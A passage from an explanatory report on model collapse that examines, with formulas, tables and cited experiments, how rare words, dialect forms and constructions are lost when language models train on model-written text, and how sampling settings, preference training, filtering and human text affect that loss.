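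No published experiment appears to test whether models trained on rewritten opinions get worse at recognizing strong opinions. A direct test would be to train one model on original comments and another on rewritten versions of them, then compare how well each identifies the stance of new, unedited comments.

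## Why rare forms disappear when models train on model output

When a model writes part of the corpus for the next one, a rare form can disappear by chance, or because models systematically use it less than people do. Chance mainly affects forms with a handful of examples, but systematic underuse can reduce even a form with millions. Most of the evidence on both is mathematical. The proofs are sound, but they describe simplified models, so they are more useful for understanding how forms are lost than for predicting how much loss to expect from a real language model.

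### Loss by chance

Suppose "youse" makes up a fraction *p* of a corpus. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly then writes a new corpus of *n* words, drawing each one independently. Each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of producing some other word, so the probability that "youse" never appears is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses this formula to explain why rare forms disappear first. The chance that a word is missing depends almost entirely on *np*, the number of times it is expected to appear. A word expected to appear once is missing from 37% of such corpora, while a word expected to appear five times is missing from only 0.7%.

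Rare words are at greater risk in real text than they would be if each word occurred independently. If all five uses of "youse" come from one quarrel between neighbours, all five may disappear together.

What happens next depends on whether developers keep the old text. In the set-up researchers call "replace", each new corpus displaces the last. If a model that learns by counting trains on a corpus without "youse", it gives the word a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later model writes the word. In "accumulate", the new text is added to the old, so the original uses remain but make up a shrinking share of the total.

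### Why the average hides the loss

Random sampling leaves a word's expected frequency unchanged, however rare the word is. If a corpus has five uses of "youse", the expected number in a new corpus of the same size is also five, and Riis shows that the expected frequency stays the same in every later generation. When a word starts with one use, 37% of new corpora have none and the rest have 1.58 on average, so the overall average is still 1. The word can still disappear from the remaining corpora in later generations, and once it's gone it can't return. Geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift and use it to explain how a harmless gene variant can vanish from a small population.

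Diversity, in contrast, does shrink on average. Let *H* be the probability that two words picked at random from a corpus are different. Suppose someone picks two words from the new corpus, putting the first back before picking the second. With probability 1/*n*, they pick the same one twice. Otherwise they have two independent draws from the old corpus, which differ with probability *H*. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by (1 − 1/*n*), and after *t* generations it is

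*H*ₜ = *H*₀ (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove an equivalent formula and show that under full replacement the model eventually produces the same word every time, which they call total collapse. The probability that a given word is the one that remains equals its original frequency. The expected time to total collapse grows at least in proportion to *n*, and their simulations suggest that it doesn't grow much faster.

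With a million words per generation, *H* would take about 693,000 generations to halve. But *H* mostly reflects common words, so a corpus could lose thousands of rare words with almost no change in *H*.

Seddik and colleagues also apply the formula to each context separately, so *n* is the number of times that context occurs. If the phrase "and ... all knew it" occurs 50 times, the diversity of words in the gap halves in about 34 generations. This estimate probably overstates the danger for large language models, which can apply what they learn in one context to similar ones.

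Riis points out that a phrase often disappears before the words in it. "Youse all knew it" could disappear, for example, while "youse" survives in other phrases. His models predict a word from the few words before it. When they have no example of what follows a particular sequence, they fall back on a shorter one, and the prose becomes more generic.

### How fast a word disappears

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. Each use leaves one copy on average in the next corpus, and the word is gone once the copies of every original use have died out. If the word starts with *c* uses, the probability that it is gone after *t* generations is approximately

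e^(−*c* *g*ₜ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₜ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−*g*ₜ)

For large *t*, *g*ₜ is close to 2/*t*, which gives the simpler formula e^(−2*c*/*t*). Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derive this simpler formula using a different method in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*. The table uses the first formula.

| Uses in the original corpus | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
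|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 68% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 14% |

Chance is therefore a danger only to forms with perhaps a few dozen examples in the whole corpus.

These formulas work well for simple models. Suresh and colleagues tested their formula on Wikipedia text with models that count short word sequences, producing a million tokens per generation. The formula held even for models that look back several words, although the proof covers only single words. Le (*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, 2026) trained similar models on books by Darwin and Melville. A prediction based on chance alone came within three percentage points of the share of rare words that survived in every generation.

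Benati and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small neural network on its own predictions of sequences made from 30 symbols. It took 311 rounds on average for the first symbol to disappear, and the timing across 100 runs closely matched their formula. Larger pretrained networks can behave differently. Le found that one lost more than expected by chance at first and less later.

### Why errors in one direction are worse

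Rare forms are less likely to disappear by chance if each generation trains on more text than the last. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) calculate how much more text each generation needs. They treat recursive training as a random walk: each generation moves the model's estimate by a random step, and a larger sample makes the step smaller.

In the simplest example, generation *t* estimates an average from *nₜ* samples that the previous generation produced. The expected squared error after many generations is the sum of 1/*nₜ* over all generations. If every generation uses the same number of samples, this sum grows without limit. It stays finite if the number of samples grows sufficiently faster than *t*, for example as *t*^1.5.

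That works because random steps partly cancel. Xu and colleagues also consider an estimate that errs slightly in the same direction every time. Then *t*^1.5 isn't enough, and the number of samples has to grow faster than *t*². Even this bias is mild, because it shrinks as the sample grows. If a model uses a word half as often as its training text does, generating more text doesn't reduce the bias.

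### Why models underuse rare forms

Limited capacity is one possible cause. A model with too few weights to represent every pattern has to get some of them wrong, and training penalizes errors on frequent words the most. Giving "the" half its true probability raises the average training penalty about 60,000 times as much as doing the same to a word that occurs once in a million.

Imperfect training can slow or speed up the loss of diversity. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compared small trained networks with exact copying. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than chance alone would cause. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster.

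The first kind of error can keep a rare word from disappearing, but it also produces things nobody would say. Gilestro therefore warns against judging such networks by how many rare items survive, because a model can keep every item and still get the proportions badly wrong.

#### How sampling settings delete a word

Even a model with perfect probabilities can underuse rare words if the software that runs it favours likely ones. A common setting is the temperature, *T*. The model gives each possible next word a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

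P(*w*) = exp(*z*_w / *T*) / Σ exp(*z* / *T*)

The sum covers all possible words. A lower temperature gives high-scoring words a larger share.

Another common setting is top-p sampling, a form of truncation. The software ranks the possible next words by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and removes the rest.

The four scores in the example below come from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), but the candidates for the gap in "and ... all knew it" are invented.

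| Word | Score | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1, top-p at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | 2.5 | 63.7% | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| they | 1.35 | 20.2% | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| we | 1.0 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 14.5% |
| youse | −1.0 | 1.9% | 0.08% | 0% |

"You" and "they" together have 83.9% of the probability, and adding "we" brings the total to 98.1%, which passes the threshold. The software then removes "youse", so the model will never write it in this gap and the formula for chance loss no longer applies. "Youse" can still appear in other contexts, such as a thread where it has already come up several times and is therefore more probable.

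A low temperature makes "youse" less likely but still possible, and the effect compounds from one model to the next. In the example, "you" is 33 times as likely as "youse" at a temperature of 1 and about 1,100 times as likely at 0.5. If another model learned those frequencies exactly and also ran at 0.5, "you" would be about 1.2 million times as likely.

Developers have good reason to use these settings, because the least likely words include many mistakes. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested models that lost much of their accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. Truncation brought accuracy at 1.3 back to within six percentage points of its level at 0.7. But truncation excludes words because they are unlikely, so it removes rare words that fit along with the mistakes.

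#### How preference training exaggerates a mild preference

The preference training that may explain why assistants soften hostile text can also squeeze out rare words. It rewards answers that people prefer, while a penalty, whose strength is *β*, keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities. In the standard theory, the best trade-off between the two gives

final odds = starting odds × (preference odds)^(1/*β*)

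Suppose "you all" and "youse" start out equally likely, and people prefer "you all" 60% of the time. The preference odds are 60/40, or 1.5. With *β* at 0.1, the final odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes "you all" 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) similarly notes that a trained model may nearly always use the same synonym, even if people have no strong preference for it.

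People who judge answers may also favor ordinary ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers that a model without this training is already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with correct answers can have a similar effect. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that this training gives the largest boost to correct answers that were already likely, and shows this for a simplified setting.

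Narrowing is not inevitable, however. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models produced text more varied than the target, and further fine-tuning on examples could correct either too little or too much diversity.

### How much human text protects rare forms

Adding new human text to the training data changes the outcome, because people can bring back a form that models trained only on model output have lost.

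Gilestro calculates how much diversity remains if each generation trains on many samples from the previous model and *m* new samples from people. If the model copies frequencies without bias and its samples far outnumber the human ones, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the level in human text. One human sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, however large the rest of the corpus is.

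This again measures diversity that comes mostly from common items. An item that makes up one in 10,000 human samples has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 new ones. To keep a particular rare form, a developer needs enough human text to contain it, preferably from the people who use it and the situations where they do.

Keeping a form is also easier than learning its correct frequency. *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (2026) analyzes an unlabeled mix of real and synthetic samples. If the number of synthetic samples grows faster than the number of real ones, each new real sample improves the frequency estimates much less. Seddik and colleagues found the same difference in simulations. When they kept 100 real samples and added more synthetic ones, diversity stayed about level, but the word frequencies moved further from the first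 model's.

### An illustration with biased models

Gilestro's result about the number of human samples assumes that models copy without bias. If models underuse a form, the *share* of human text matters too. The following calculation is this report's own illustration.

Let *h* be the rate at which people use a form, such as uses per million words. Models write a share *a* of each new corpus, and they use the form at a fraction *k* of its rate in the corpus they trained on. If that rate was *p*, the rate in the next corpus is

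*p*(next) = (1 − *a*)*h* + *akp*

The first term is the human contribution and the second is the models'. The rate stops changing when *p*(next) equals *p*, which happens at

*p* = *h*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ak*)

If *k* is 1, the rate settles at *h* for any *a* below 1, so unbiased models don't lower the average rate, just as chance alone doesn't. If *k* is below 1, the rate settles below *h*, but above zero as long as people write some of the text.

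For a rough idea of the effect's size, *a* can be 0.35, Pew's estimate of the share of recent web pages with AI text. The values of *k* come from Chen and Chen's removal rates for profanity. Llama-3.1-8B removed 82%, which gives a *k* of 0.18, and Qwen3-14B removed 26%, which gives 0.74.

These values are only a rough guide. They come from models editing a message that already contained swearing, and a chatbot writing from an ordinary prompt may swear far less. The 35% also includes edited pages and pages that are only partly AI text.

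| Model-written share (*a*) | Fraction reproduced (*k*) | Rate after one generation | Rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.74 | 0.91*h* | 0.88*h* |
| 35% | 0.18 | 0.71*h* | 0.69*h* |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.77*h* | 0.30*h* |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.26*h* | 0.12*h* |
| 100% | 0.74 | 0.74*h* | 0 |
| 100% | 0.18 | 0.18*h* | 0 |

When models write 35% of the corpus, most of the loss happens in the first generation. Each later generation multiplies the remaining distance from the long-run rate by *ak*, which is at most 0.26 in these two rows. Repeated training does much more damage when models write most of the corpus. With *a* at 90% and *k* at 0.74, the rate falls by less than a quarter in the first generation but eventually settles 70% below its starting value.

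The calculation assumes that each model trains only on the newest corpus and that people's habits stay the same. Adding old crawls to the training data would raise the share of human text and reduce the loss. The calculation also ignores chance, which is reasonable for a word with millions of uses but not for one with ten.

The same formula applies to words that models overuse, such as "delve". If models used a word at twice its rate in their training text and wrote 35% of each corpus, the word's rate in the corpus would settle at about 2.2 times the human rate.

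### Why editing is different

An assistant that edits a draft starts from something a person has just written. If assistants edit a share *a* of the relevant texts and remove the form from them at a rate *d*, the published rate is

*h*(1 − *ad*)

The next year, people write new drafts that again use the form at rate *h*, so the result is the same and the loss doesn't compound. If *d* equals 1 − *k*, the resulting rate matches the table's rate after one generation. Even if assistants edited every draft and removed 82% of the form's uses, its rate would stay at 0.18*h* instead of falling to zero.

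Editing could still compound in two ways. Later assistants might remove rare forms more often, for example because they trained on text in which "youse" was already rarer and so give it a lower probability. Having the word in the draft they are editing makes this less likely. People might also start to write differently themselves.

### What happens if writers adapt to models

In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) model this second possibility. They represent each writer's style as a list of frequencies for words, constructions and other features. Every writer has a preferred style *r* and sees text from a model with style *q*. Over time, the writer's own style settles at

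(1 − *λ*)*r* + *λq*

Here *λ* measures how strongly the writer conforms, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (complete imitation). How quickly a writer adapts affects only how long this takes.

If everyone has the same *λ* and uses the same unchanging model, the difference between any two writers' usage shrinks to (1 − *λ*) times the difference between their preferences. Suppose one writer in 100 prefers to use "youse" 100 times per million words, and neither the other 99 nor the model ever uses it. If *λ* is 0.5, the first writer ends up using it 50 times per million words, and the average across all 100 falls from 1 to 0.5. Unlike editing alone, this lowers *h*, the rate in people's drafts.

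Retraining the model on everyone's writing makes its style the average of the writers' preferred styles, provided that all writers conform equally and contribute equally to the training text. The model now uses "youse" once per million words. The first writer uses it 50.5 times per million and each of the others 0.5 times, so the average is still 1.

"Youse" hasn't become rarer in this case, but it is a weaker clue to who is writing, because almost half of its uses now come from people who would never have used it on their own. Writers differ as little as they do with the unchanging model. The average use of "youse" stays the same only because the retrained model copies it exactly, and a model that underuses rare forms would lower it.

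Personalized models preserve more of the differences than a shared model does. Thejaswi and colleagues use *ρ* for the share of a model's feedback that comes from its own user; the rest comes from everyone. Differences then shrink to (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *ρλ*) of their preferred size. With *λ* at 0.5 and *ρ* at two thirds, 75% of the difference remains, compared with 50% for a shared model. If each model learns only from its own user, the differences don't shrink at all.

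They also consider how much people would choose to conform. In their model, a writer gains from being easy to read, loses something by giving up a preferred style, and gains from standing out. Other writers also benefit when one stands out, but that writer has no reason to take their benefit into account. If the weights on the three motives are 3, 1 and 1, each writer chooses a *λ* of 2/3, while 1/2 would be best for the group. If people don't value distinctiveness, the gap disappears, and a common style is simply useful.

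These results depend on *λ*, which nobody has measured. The simulations use invented writers and ten abstract features, and the model leaves out every other influence on how people write. For dialect, *λ* may be small, since people mostly learn words like "youse" from family and neighbours.

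## What recursive-training experiments found

Experiments with real language models support the main mathematical prediction that text becomes less varied, and loses rare constructions first, when each generation trains on the previous one's output. But the strongest effects come from experiments that discard most or all of the human text, which developers have no reason to do. Most of the experiments also measure the variety of models' output, which can shrink long before models stop understanding human writing.

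### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model generated a training set for the next model, which generated one for the model after it, and so on. The researchers ran one version in which later models trained on none of the original articles and another in which 10% of the original text stayed in the training data. Models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text in both versions, but only slightly when the 10% was kept.

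The researchers also used the original model to score how probable each generation's text was. Later generations produced more text that scored as highly probable, but also some that the original model would almost never have produced. The distribution of scores therefore developed a longer tail, although the paper is famous for finding that "tails of the original content distribution disappear".

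The experiment is good evidence that typical output became more typical while accumulated errors formed a new tail of improbable text. Perplexity doesn't distinguish these errors from rare human language, since "youse all knew it" and a garbled sentence may be equally improbable. The experiment doesn't identify which rare words or constructions disappeared.

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) measured variety more directly, in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. Most of the measures fell as models were trained on stories and abstracts written by earlier models. Variety in sentence structure fell most, and the researchers concluded that synthetic text affects the diversity of form more than that of content. For the abstracts, the models' scores for sentence structure fell below those of human writers only in later generations, so an experiment that stopped after one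 round could have missed the decline.

Perplexity fell over the same generations, which normally means a model is improving. The researchers suggest that the models were instead fitting a narrower kind of text too closely and losing rare language.

### Replace or accumulate

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, challenged the set-up of the earlier experiments. They found that error keeps growing if each generation's text replaces the previous generation's, but not if it is added to a pool that still contains the original human data.

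The earlier example, in which each generation estimates an average from equally many new samples, shows why. Call the expected squared error of the first estimate one unit. Under replacement, each generation adds another unit. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only a tenth of the tenth generation's data. Its random error therefore counts a tenth as much, and adds only a hundredth of a unit to the squared error. The total is

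1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units.

This argument covers only random errors, and accumulation protects less well against systematic underuse. Suppose models use "youse" at 74% of its rate in their training text, the milder of the two values in the earlier illustration, and people add no new text. If the pool holds *t* equal batches, adding a model-written one multiplies the overall rate of "youse" by (*t* + 0.74)/(*t* + 1). After ten model-written batches, the rate is 58% of the original, compared with 5% under replacement. After a hundred, it is 33% and still falling.

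A developer who trains on the whole accumulated pool still gives the model as many human examples as before, but one limited to a fixed-size sample gives it fewer each time. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also points out that the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data if too much synthetic data accumulates.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied regression, in which a model learns to predict a number. They found that larger training sets can stop improving performance when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. They also found that larger models can make the problem worse, although their theory suggests that models past a certain size may reduce it.

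The error can level off at a high or low value, so the result isn't necessarily alarming. If 1% of a corpus is model text that never contains "youse", a model that counts words will underestimate the word's frequency in human text by 1%, however large the corpus. More data of the same kind can't remove that error, but an error that small probably wouldn't change a moderation decision.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) predicted in *A Tale of Tails* that synthetic data could slow improvement in several ways, including the "un-learning" of skills, and tested the theory on arithmetic and on text from Llama 2. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, for a single round of training, the right kind of synthetic text can help overall, even though it contains a narrower range of word sequences.

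These findings are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error can stay within a limit, and Dohmatob and colleagues found that it can stop falling as the amount of data grows.

### One word for several problems

Much of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in the literature and notes that the same results can count as collapse under one definition but not another. *Context Collapse* (2026) spells out several of these definitions. The table applies seven definitions to a corpus that loses every "youse" and nothing else.

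| What "collapse" means | Would losing "youse" count? |
|---|---|
| Performance drops quickly and severely | No |
| Average error grows without limit | No |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No |
| Extra data helps less than it used to | Not by itself |
| A whole kind of real text disappears or blurs into another | Only if the rest of the dialect went too |
| Rare real text disappears | Yes |
| The model produces things unlike any real text | No |

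Researchers can therefore show that collapse is avoidable in the first three senses without showing that rare language is safe. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no runaway error if data accumulate, but they expect real tail data to be lost, though how fast is still unclear.

Xu and colleagues add that an average over many possible training histories is a poor guide for developers, who go through only one. They prefer to ask how likely a single history is to end far from the truth.

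### What a stable average can hide

Average loss is almost useless for detecting that one rare word has disappeared. Suppose "youse" occurs once in a million words, and a later model gives it a thousandth of the probability that an earlier model did. The loss on that word rises by about 6.9, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000069. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 16 would become about 16.0001.

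Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for a less extreme version of this problem. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. After training the model on these biographies, they compared three regimes:

- **Human-only training:** the model kept training on the human biographies.
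- **Iterative regeneration:** each new model started from the same saved version and trained on biographies written by the previous model.
- **Recursive contamination:** one model kept training on its own latest output.

The two synthetic regimes differed in how the model wrote biographies. In the "seeded" regime, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it wrote only about 52% of the text. In the "few-shot" regime, it saw three human examples and wrote a whole biography.

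The main measure was a gap score, which is higher when the model's success at recognizing a profession depends more on whether the biography is of a man or a woman. The table also includes results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Training | Highest gap score | Final gap score | Final MMLU score | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after human biographies | – | 13.18 | 42.14 | 16.07 |
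| Iterative, seeded | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.14 | 15.64 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.31 | 14.32 |
| Recursive, seeded | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 10.55 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.63 | 11.30 |

(The rows for synthetic text cover five rounds.)

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before standard measures show much damage. The falling perplexity only weakly supports this, because they measured it on each round's own training text. Model-written biographies are probably easier to predict, so the fall from 16.07 to 10.55 doesn't mean that the model got better at human language. General ability wasn't stable in the recursive regime either. The model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU with seeded biographies, and all of it with few-shot biographies. The low final gap in the few-shot case doesn't indicate a recovery, because the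 model had also become worse at recognizing professions.

The first round of seeded iterative training is better evidence. The gap rose from 13.18 to 17.51 while MMLU and perplexity hardly changed. But the gap fell to 14.15 in the third round before rising again. Training on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18, so synthetic text isn't the only thing that widens it.

Something similar could happen to offensive language. A slur in a friendly greeting goes against the usual association, as does a biography of a male nurse. If a model drifts towards the most common association, it could misread both without doing much worse on average.

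### Many bags, but fewer typical ones

Even a direct count of a rare category can fail to show a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on a mix of fresh real images and images made by the previous generation of generators. The real images came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They applied random noise to some of the synthetic images.

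After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had changed other items just enough for the classifier to label them as bags, and had made real bags less typical.

The count of "youse" could mislead in the same way. If models use the word mainly in caricatures of Irish or Australian speech, a corpus might contain many examples of it but few that show how people actually use it.

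Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict such losses without running every generation. They trained many models for a single generation, recorded how each responded to its training data, and calculated what would happen over six generations. In one test on points in a plane, the rare group made up 5% of the real data, and 40 of the 128 training examples in each generation were fresh real data. The method predicted a 26% chance that the core of the rare group would fall below half its original share, and this happened in 26% of independent six-generation runs. When the researchers applied stronger noise to only a quarter of the synthetic points, the method predicted 50% and the runs gave 52%.

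When the rare group made up only 0.6% of the real data, the observed risks fell to 2.5% and 11%, the opposite of what we would expect if rarer groups were always more vulnerable. Presumably, noise pushed enough common points into the tiny core to keep its count up. This would be another case of a category that still appears in the counts but no longer represents the original rare group.

The researchers tried the method on such points with ten kinds of generator. It worked for nine, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and failed for the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing over the generations. None of the generators was a language model, but if the method also works for language models, researchers could estimate long-term risks to rare words without retraining a large model many times.

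### Which constructions disappear first

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on language. The researchers started from iterated learning, an idea in linguistics. When people learn a language from earlier learners, each generation tends to make it more regular, because irregular forms are harder to learn from a few examples. Guo, Wu and Yiu expected language models to do the same.

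The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, which replaced the previous training text. The next model started from the original pretrained version and trained on the new text. They ran each condition five times.

To measure variety, they used software to identify 50 English constructions. The table gives results for LLaMA-2 without any filtering of its output.

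| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Diversity left among the rarest quarter of constructions | 32% |
| Diversity left among the commonest quarter | 88% |
| Average survival of constructions that depend on context | 4.2 generations |
| Average survival of constructions such as passives and comparatives | 6.1 generations |
| Average survival of basic sentence patterns | 8.7 generations |
| Fall in irregular verb forms | 42.7% |

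Constructions that depend on context include rhetorical questions, such as "Did anyone really think they'd fix it?", and sentences that name their topic first, such as "That bridge, they were never gonna fix it." People use both when they argue, so losing examples of them could matter for moderation even if no swear word disappeared.

It's less clear that these constructions disappeared first because they depend on context. Common constructions also survived longer, with a correlation of 0.73 between survival and a measure of frequency, so rarity may explain much of the order in which constructions disappeared.

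Rare irregular verbs went early too. By the third generation, the models were replacing "wrung" with "wringed", while "went" mostly survived all ten.

Sampling settings probably caused part of the loss. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Guo and colleagues found that a lower temperature sped up the loss, but this doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of top-p truncation.

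They also found that the exponent in Zipf's law fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which they interpret as a narrower vocabulary. But a lower exponent normally indicates the opposite, since it means that word frequencies are more even and the most common words make up less of the text.

The experiment also provides little evidence about forgetting, because every generation started from the same pretrained model. LLaMA-2's pretraining data included huge numbers of rhetorical questions, so the tenth-generation model might well have interpreted one correctly even if it seldom produced any.

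### When filtering speeds up the loss

Selecting good output partly worked as a remedy in that experiment. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it was consistent and whether it survived summarizing. When they kept the top 70%, irregular verb forms fell by 15.3% instead of 42.7%. The quality filter also helped preserve the systematic link between form and meaning, which they measured too, while keeping a random 70% did not.

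Filtering can also do harm if it favours text that resembles a narrow sample. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 rounds of recursive training on several kinds of numerical data. Accumulating data without selection preserved between 95% and 104% of the original spread. Keeping only the samples closest to a chosen target preserved less than 15%, even though the original data stayed in the pool.

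Accumulation fails here because every new batch is narrower than the pool it joins. After 200 equal batches, the original data make up only 1/201 of the pool. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the spread shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of rounds, the same kind of slow decline as in the "youse" illustration.

The researchers also ran a small test on language. They repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on news summaries, keeping generated samples that shared many words with summaries of technology news. The resulting models did worse on other topics than models trained on randomly selected samples.

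Whether filtering protects rare language depends on what the filter selects for. Filtering for passages that a reader can understand might keep "youse all knew it", but filtering for passages that resemble an encyclopedia probably wouldn't.

### Do small languages and dialects lose first?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse will harm "low-resource" communities first and most. These communities have little text online, or lack the money and computing power to collect data and train models. Model output can more easily swamp a small stock of human text, and many of these communities' language forms are already rare in training data. Replacing lost text is expensive, and large archives of text from before chatbots exist mainly for widely used languages.

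Another argument is economic. The amount of human text a community puts online depends on its resources, whereas AI makes text cheap for everyone. Poorer communities might therefore publish less text than richer ones, but with a higher share written by models.

The argument about swamping needs qualifying because, in the earlier illustration with biased models, the proportion lost depended on the share of model text. A language with a million pages and one with a billion would lose the same proportion if their shares were equal. The smaller language would still be worse off, because it could be left with so few examples that the rest disappear by chance. Jarvis and colleagues accept that languages with the same share of synthetic text would face similar degradation, and that widely used languages might even suffer more at first.

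Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that AI text has so far been less common, on average, in other languages than in English. But large languages such as German and Spanish probably dominate that average, and the share of AI text in the smallest languages could be very different.

The paper's only experiment doesn't settle the question either. It measured how well GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicted sentences in several languages. English and French were more predictable than Indonesian and Albanian. Adding sentences generated by GPT-2 shifted all the distributions towards lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text, and they began to overlap.

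The paper describes no retraining, so the result may only mean that GPT-2 assigns high probability to its own sentences. Swedish and Polish shifted the most, although both have more speakers than Albanian. The paper calls the result preliminary, and it is best treated as a reason to run the experiment properly.

The argument mostly leaves out how dialects differ from languages. Dialect forms may disappear more easily than a small language because they are harder to protect. A developer can use software to find Albanian pages and give them more weight, but "youse" is scattered through English text. Losing dialect forms may also do less damage to understanding, because a model trained on standard English can still interpret most of a comment in a related dialect, while no other language is close enough to Albanian to help in the same way.

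### From the laboratory to the web

None of the experiments above tracked swear words, slurs or English dialect forms across model generations. The closest substitutes are the rare constructions and irregular verbs studied in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Those results make it plausible that a chatbot trained mainly on chatbot output would write less slang, but they don't show how fast slurs would disappear or whether a later model would misunderstand them.

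A direct experiment would start with forum posts that contain a known number of rare language forms. It would keep a realistic share of human text in every generation and count how many of those forms remained. Most importantly, it would test whether each model still understood new posts by people.

Real conditions differ from those in the laboratory in several ways, and not all of them make the web safer.

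Many models write text for the web, so one model's output might fill another's gaps. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes this case in its title. But assistants often share habits and can influence each other. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three models from American, Chinese and French companies each repeatedly write a sentence about the future of Bitcoin. The models shared a pool that began with 20 human posts. At each step, every model read a random half of the pool and added a new post. After 60 steps, a measure of the distance between the models' average answers had fallen from about 20 to 5.

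This was a harsh test because about 90% of the pool was synthetic by the end and nobody added new human posts. The posts were also in the models' prompts rather than their training data, so the experiment is better evidence that models imitate text in their prompts than that they lose what they learned in training.

Whether a model collapses also depends on where its training data comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks in which models train on each other's output. In its simplified setting, a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, provided that the text comes from a model whose own data sources are all stable. Errors then don't grow, but the model still can't learn a word that its source model never writes.

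The web's greatest advantage over many laboratory experiments is probably its supply of new human text. These experiments stop adding human writing after the first generation, but people still use dialect words such as "youse" in posts every day.

Old archives also help, at least for English, but they only preserve language that existed when they were saved. A model can learn "youse" and decades of established slurs from them, but not an insult that people invent next year or a new meaning for an old one. For those, moderators would depend on recent text, which has the highest share of writing produced or edited by models.

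## How developers filter and rephrase training text

Developers delete some rare language on purpose and lose more of it as a side effect of cleaning. In open training corpora, word lists and quality filters have removed far more swearing and dialect than writing assistants plausibly have. Many developers now also have a model rewrite web pages before pretraining, and hardly anyone has measured how this affects slang or dialect.

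### A forum thread goes through the filters

Suppose the complaint about the bridge is one of 50 comments on a page, and a crawler copied the page with its swearing intact. The page must then pass a series of filters, whose order and strictness vary between developers. For example, Google researchers filtered Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl to build a corpus called C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the main steps.

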